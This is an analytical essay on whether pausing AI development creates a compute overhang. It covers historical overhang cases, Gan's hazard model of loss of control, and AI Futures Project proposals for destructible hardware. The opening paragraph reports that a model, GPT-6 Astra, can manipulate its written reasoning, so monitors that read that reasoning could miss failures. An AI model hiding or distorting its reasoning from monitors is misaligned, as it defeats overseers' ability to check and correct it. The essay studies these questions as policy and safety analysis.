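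Monitoring may also become less useful as AI improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that researchers could rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning and that some models can complete complex tasks without writing any. This is the strongest evidence from 2026 for Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because methods that detect failures in today's agents could miss them in later ones, and people would not have learned how to prevent them.

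Time late in AI development is also worth less if competition keeps companies from using it. Pachocki said the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defensive AI systems, but also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit.

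The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on how accurately a model predicts text, but Pachocki accepts that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If companies can't agree on when to stop, a late year will mostly give them more time to compete, and v could easily be too low to justify hurrying.

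## Does a pause build up an overhang?

If powerful AI is safer when it arrives while hardware is scarce, pausing development could make AI more dangerous. Factories would keep making chips while training stopped, and developers could use all the new chips as soon as training resumed. AI might then jump within months to where it would have been without the pause, and people would lose the chance to study and get used to the systems in between.

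This version of the argument works only if hardware keeps accumulating during the pause and developers can quickly turn it into better AI afterwards. Even then, a pause may be worthwhile, because people can use the extra time.

### What accumulates in each kind of pause

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, breaks AI capability into three parts: how much developers invest, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much ability the software gets from each operation. Each can grow during a pause, and the gains multiply. If developers can spend twice as much, on chips that provide four times as much computing per dollar, with software that is three times as efficient, their first training run after the pause is effectively 24 times as large as the last one before it. Some of the post's numbers are arbitrary, so it can't predict how large a real jump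 would be.

A pause on large training runs would stop very little, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and researchers would keep finding better algorithms in small experiments. A pause on all AI research would hold back algorithms too, if governments could enforce it, but the number of chips would still grow. A pause on chip production would keep the number of chips the same while researchers found ways to do more with them.

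The table shows how two years of each pause would change the overhang ratio, R = H/C, for a system that developers could almost build today. It assumes that the stock of chips triples every year unless production stops, and that the hardware needed to run one copy falls by two-thirds every year unless research stops.

| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Fall in hardware per copy | Rise in R |
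|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| All AI research | 9-fold | none | 9-fold |
| Chip production | none | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Research and chip production | none | none | none |

R for the same system would also rise 81-fold in two years without a pause, so a pause on large training runs doesn't create extra chips. The danger is that the system first appears when R is already 81 times as high, instead of appearing early and spreading as the chips arrive.

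### When would progress catch up?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman examined the argument by asking what would happen if a government temporarily capped training compute. He used "overhang" mainly to mean room for larger training runs.

He first considered two extremes. Progress might follow an underlying curve that labs return to once the pause ends, or it might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where. One way to approach the question is to ask how much worse GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute is what matters, and a lab with enough chips can skip the intermediate steps. The answer also affects competition, because a leading lab that pauses loses its lead if progress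 resumes at the old rate but can regain it if progress catches up.

The jump also happens only if the cap ends suddenly or labs evade it. A cap might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. If the cap is stable and nobody can evade it, what labs could do without it doesn't matter. Stein-Perlman therefore advised governments to plan what follows a cap, such as a gradual increase in the limit or required safety tests for large runs.

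AI progress also leads to more AI progress. Better models earn money, attract investors and researchers, help with programming and produce useful data. A lab also learns from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A pause interrupts all of this, so progress is less likely to catch up fully afterward. On the other hand, frightening new abilities might turn the public against AI and slow progress, and a pause would postpone that reaction. But Stein-Perlman thought the effects that speed up progress were stronger.

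Finally, he asked how much worse it is to get two years of progress in one jump than over two years. He thought it was worse, because he too valued time late in AI development more than time early on. Stopping only the release of new models would preserve some of the value of that later time, because labs could still share the models with safety researchers, though the public would have less chance to adapt.

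Stein-Perlman called the claim that slowing AI is bad because it creates an overhang "far too strong". It doesn't apply to policies that make computing more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, and even a cap on training compute might cause no jump.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for historical cases of overhang. A case counted only if a technology stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input to it kept getting better. Progress after the pause also had to be unusually fast because of the better input. He searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

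The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and the first record by a jet-powered car began two years of very rapid gains. Speeds didn't quite catch up to the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger thought somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

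Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with steady growth, a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. But the pause was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes at once and most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

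American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was that kind of pause. Manufacturing in general improved a lot during those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

He offered three explanations for finding so little. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which remain. Second, a ban drives away investors and talented people, and the people take longer to return than the investors. Third, an industry under a ban buys less of its main input, so that input improves more slowly too.

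Commenters on the forum copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as another case. The treaty limited the size of navies between the world wars, and after it lapsed in 1936 the United States built ships very quickly. By one commenter's count, its aircraft carrier strength rose about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a possible overhang in the American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. The data were very poor, and some figures were apparently wrong by a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty.

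The search is good evidence that overhangs are rare, but weaker evidence about what would follow an AI pause. Governments seldom stop a technology and then release it completely, so most of the several hundred graphs are not tests of the idea. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also noted that most technologies are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, whereas AI might be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger's point about investors is probably weaker now, because AI companies have large revenues and could survive a short pause on new models by selling the ones they have.

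His first explanation seems the most likely to carry over to AI. A government that had stopped AI development because it was dangerous would probably not lift every restriction at once. But restrictions set by an international agreement could end much more suddenly if the agreement collapsed.

### Would the chips keep coming?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post written in 2023 and published in 2024, argues that a pause would slow everything AI depends on. Companies would buy fewer chips, manufacturers would spend less on new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the remaining work has to be done in sequence, so using up an overhang could take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause.

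According to the post, the rebound would also have to be very fast to do harm. Most people who worry about overhangs think safety researchers will learn the most in the last few years before superintelligent AI. If that period would have lasted about two years without a pause, researchers end up with less time near the end only if the rebound takes months, or perhaps a year. And if dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause delays it whatever happens afterwards.

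In the comments, a critic estimated how large the first training run after a three-year pause could be. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was about four times as good as its predecessor at running AI models. Three more such generations would give a 64-fold gain, better algorithms would give another 64-fold gain, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much. Together, these would make the run effectively about 32,000 times larger.

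The estimate assumes a new generation of cards every year, but more than two years passed between the 4090 and the 5090. Using the real interval and keeping the other assumptions, the total is about 300. That would still be a very large jump if developers could use it all at once.

The two sides also disagreed about the chip shortage of 2023. The post cited it as evidence that manufacturers are cautious even in a boom and would cut back sharply if their biggest customers stopped training. The critic replied that physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories, that Nvidia also sells chips for games, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. Another commenter thought the post was right about a thorough pause on research but wrong about a pause on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the problem in place. A limited pause would also let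 smaller companies catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be ready to race when it ended.

By 2026 the critic's point about demand had become stronger. According to Epoch AI, demand for running AI models is growing much faster than capacity, so customers could probably absorb the chips that a training pause freed. Much of the hardware for the next year or two is also already under construction. But Epoch AI notes that companies build very large data centres in phases, so they could cancel the later buildings if a pause looked likely to last. A short pause on training would therefore barely slow hardware growth, while a pause of five or ten years might slow it a lot, because investors are partly paying for models that don't exist yet.

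The pauses at AI companies in 2026 were too short to test any of this. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for less than two weeks in September, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new models by six weeks. If the world's stock of chips was tripling every year, it grew by about 3% during OpenAI's pause and 14% during Anthropic's delay. It isn't clear how either company used its chips in the meantime. They could have used them to serve customers or run safety experiments, or left them idle. Only if the companies had trouble finding other uses for the chips would this be evidence that a longer pause would reduce their orders.

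### A model in which catching up lowers the risk

Even if a rebound happens, it might not be dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tests this with an economic model of a single AI developer. The model covers the period from AI that can do all of a company's software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

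Gan divides the danger into two kinds, following Bostrom. State risk accrues with time spent at a level of capability, because a model has more chances to do harm the longer people run it. Step risk accrues with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. If safety research achieves nothing, the monthly danger is

λ = h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress),

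where F is the level of capability, h is the state risk per month at that level, and k is the step risk for each unit of capability gained. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). (This H is unrelated to the H in the overhang ratio.) A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, which the scenario divides equally between state and step risk.

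Moving faster reduces state risk, because the developer spends less time at each level. It leaves total step risk unchanged, because doubling the speed doubles the step risk per month but halves the number of months.

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing about safety. The pause adds 12 months of state risk, but this comes to only 0.0282 because the AI is still fairly weak. The developer's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so after a year the developer resumes at twice its original speed. Its advantage over the full-speed schedule then shrinks, but it still passes through the last and most dangerous levels about 35% faster. It finishes about five months late instead of twelve.

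The faster passage reduces state risk by 0.201, so the total hazard falls by about 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

Starting the pause later means waiting with a more dangerous model. Gan gives the results for a pause at the start and puts the break-even point at month 12.8. The other figures in the table come from applying the same formula to his scenario's assumptions.

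| Month the pause starts | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 points |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | −4.9 points |
| 12.8 | 0.268 | 0.268 | none |
| 15 | 0.617 | 0.246 | +7.7 points |

In this model, an early pause helps only because the supply of compute keeps growing, which the overhang argument treats as the danger. If the supply stopped growing during the pause, the developer would resume at its old speed, save nothing and add 0.0282 of hazard.

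That result depends on step risk rising exactly in proportion to speed, but it might rise faster. If a new model arrives before people have finished testing the last one, they may miss a problem they would have caught at half the speed, and problems in several models may overlap. People who worry about overhangs usually have this in mind.

Nobody has measured how step risk changes with speed, but if step risk per month rises with the square of speed, moving twice as fast through a stretch of capability doubles its total step risk. Under that assumption, with the rest of the scenario unchanged, the faster passage after an early pause adds about 0.29 of step risk. This exceeds the saving of 0.173, so the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78%. Gan warns that the result could reverse in this way and adds that Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause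 can backfire.

The model's numbers are also judgments. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the equal split between state and step risk is Gan's assumption. Other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe much lower, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. The model also leaves out any danger after the period ends, when a developer might still lose control of its AI.

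The assumption that people learn nothing about safety during the pause may matter more than any of these. Gan also simulated a pause in which the developer moves its research chips to safety work, under ten assumptions about how that work reduces the risk. The probability of catastrophe fell by 21 to 68 percentage points. If safety research is anywhere near that productive, what people do during the pause matters far more than the speed of progress afterwards.

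### Limiting the chips as well

A pause could avoid an overhang by limiting hardware along with software. In 2010, Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law but expected little support for it. Limiting hardware may be easier now because the industry is concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. A commenter on the 2024 critique preferred this kind of pause because developers can make up lost time in software much more easily than manufacturers can make up a five-year delay to a factory.

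AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes four ways to slow AI in one country, none of which stops chip production. The government could make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a pause. It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could require companies to do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old. Or it could have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and cap that risk, perhaps at 1% a month.

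The first option keeps the chips busy, but a company could move them back to training on the day the rule ended, and by then each copy of its models might need fewer of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run and that companies might stockpile data for later training. Minimum shares let some capability research continue, so less unused potential builds up. But if safety research achieves nothing, slow progress adds risk because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In that case, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points in Gan's scenario, and a rule requiring older models raises it by 16.8.

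The AI Futures Project is not very worried about overhang from a slowdown in one country, since it expects such a slowdown to last at most a year or so before China catches up. International agreements could last for years or decades. The group warns that they would produce "dry tinder", large amounts of compute that nobody is using to improve AI, and that this could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo said developers might then race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. If the stock of chips tripled every year, that much would build up in about two to four years.

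Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why the danger depends on what would have happened without an agreement. If a rapid intelligence explosion was coming anyway and 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk of extinction at only 10%, the stored chips could cause an explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. People who think scarce hardware is a strong safeguard therefore have the most reason to fear a pause that lets hardware accumulate.

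The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, addresses the overhang by making new hardware destructible. The United States and China would agree to slow AI down, and each could destroy any computing capacity the other had built since the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the hardware they had when they signed it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the arrangement as a system of kill switches held by the rival. In Forethought's example, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted permission.

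Their algorithms would have changed during the agreement. Plan A would also have developers publish their research, so everyone could use any better methods they found. If one copy then needed only a tenth as much hardware, R would be ten times as high as before the agreement, even after both sides had destroyed every new chip.

Better algorithms would also help anyone who cheated. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the agreement, and would find it hard to stay hidden. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, about three years of progress would make up for the missing chips.

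Governments also have to be willing to carry out the threat to destroy chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how each side could destroy the other's compute but barely covers how the two would make decisions together. Without an agreed way to settle disputes, a government that suspected cheating might have to either ignore it or lose its own new data centres along with its rival's.
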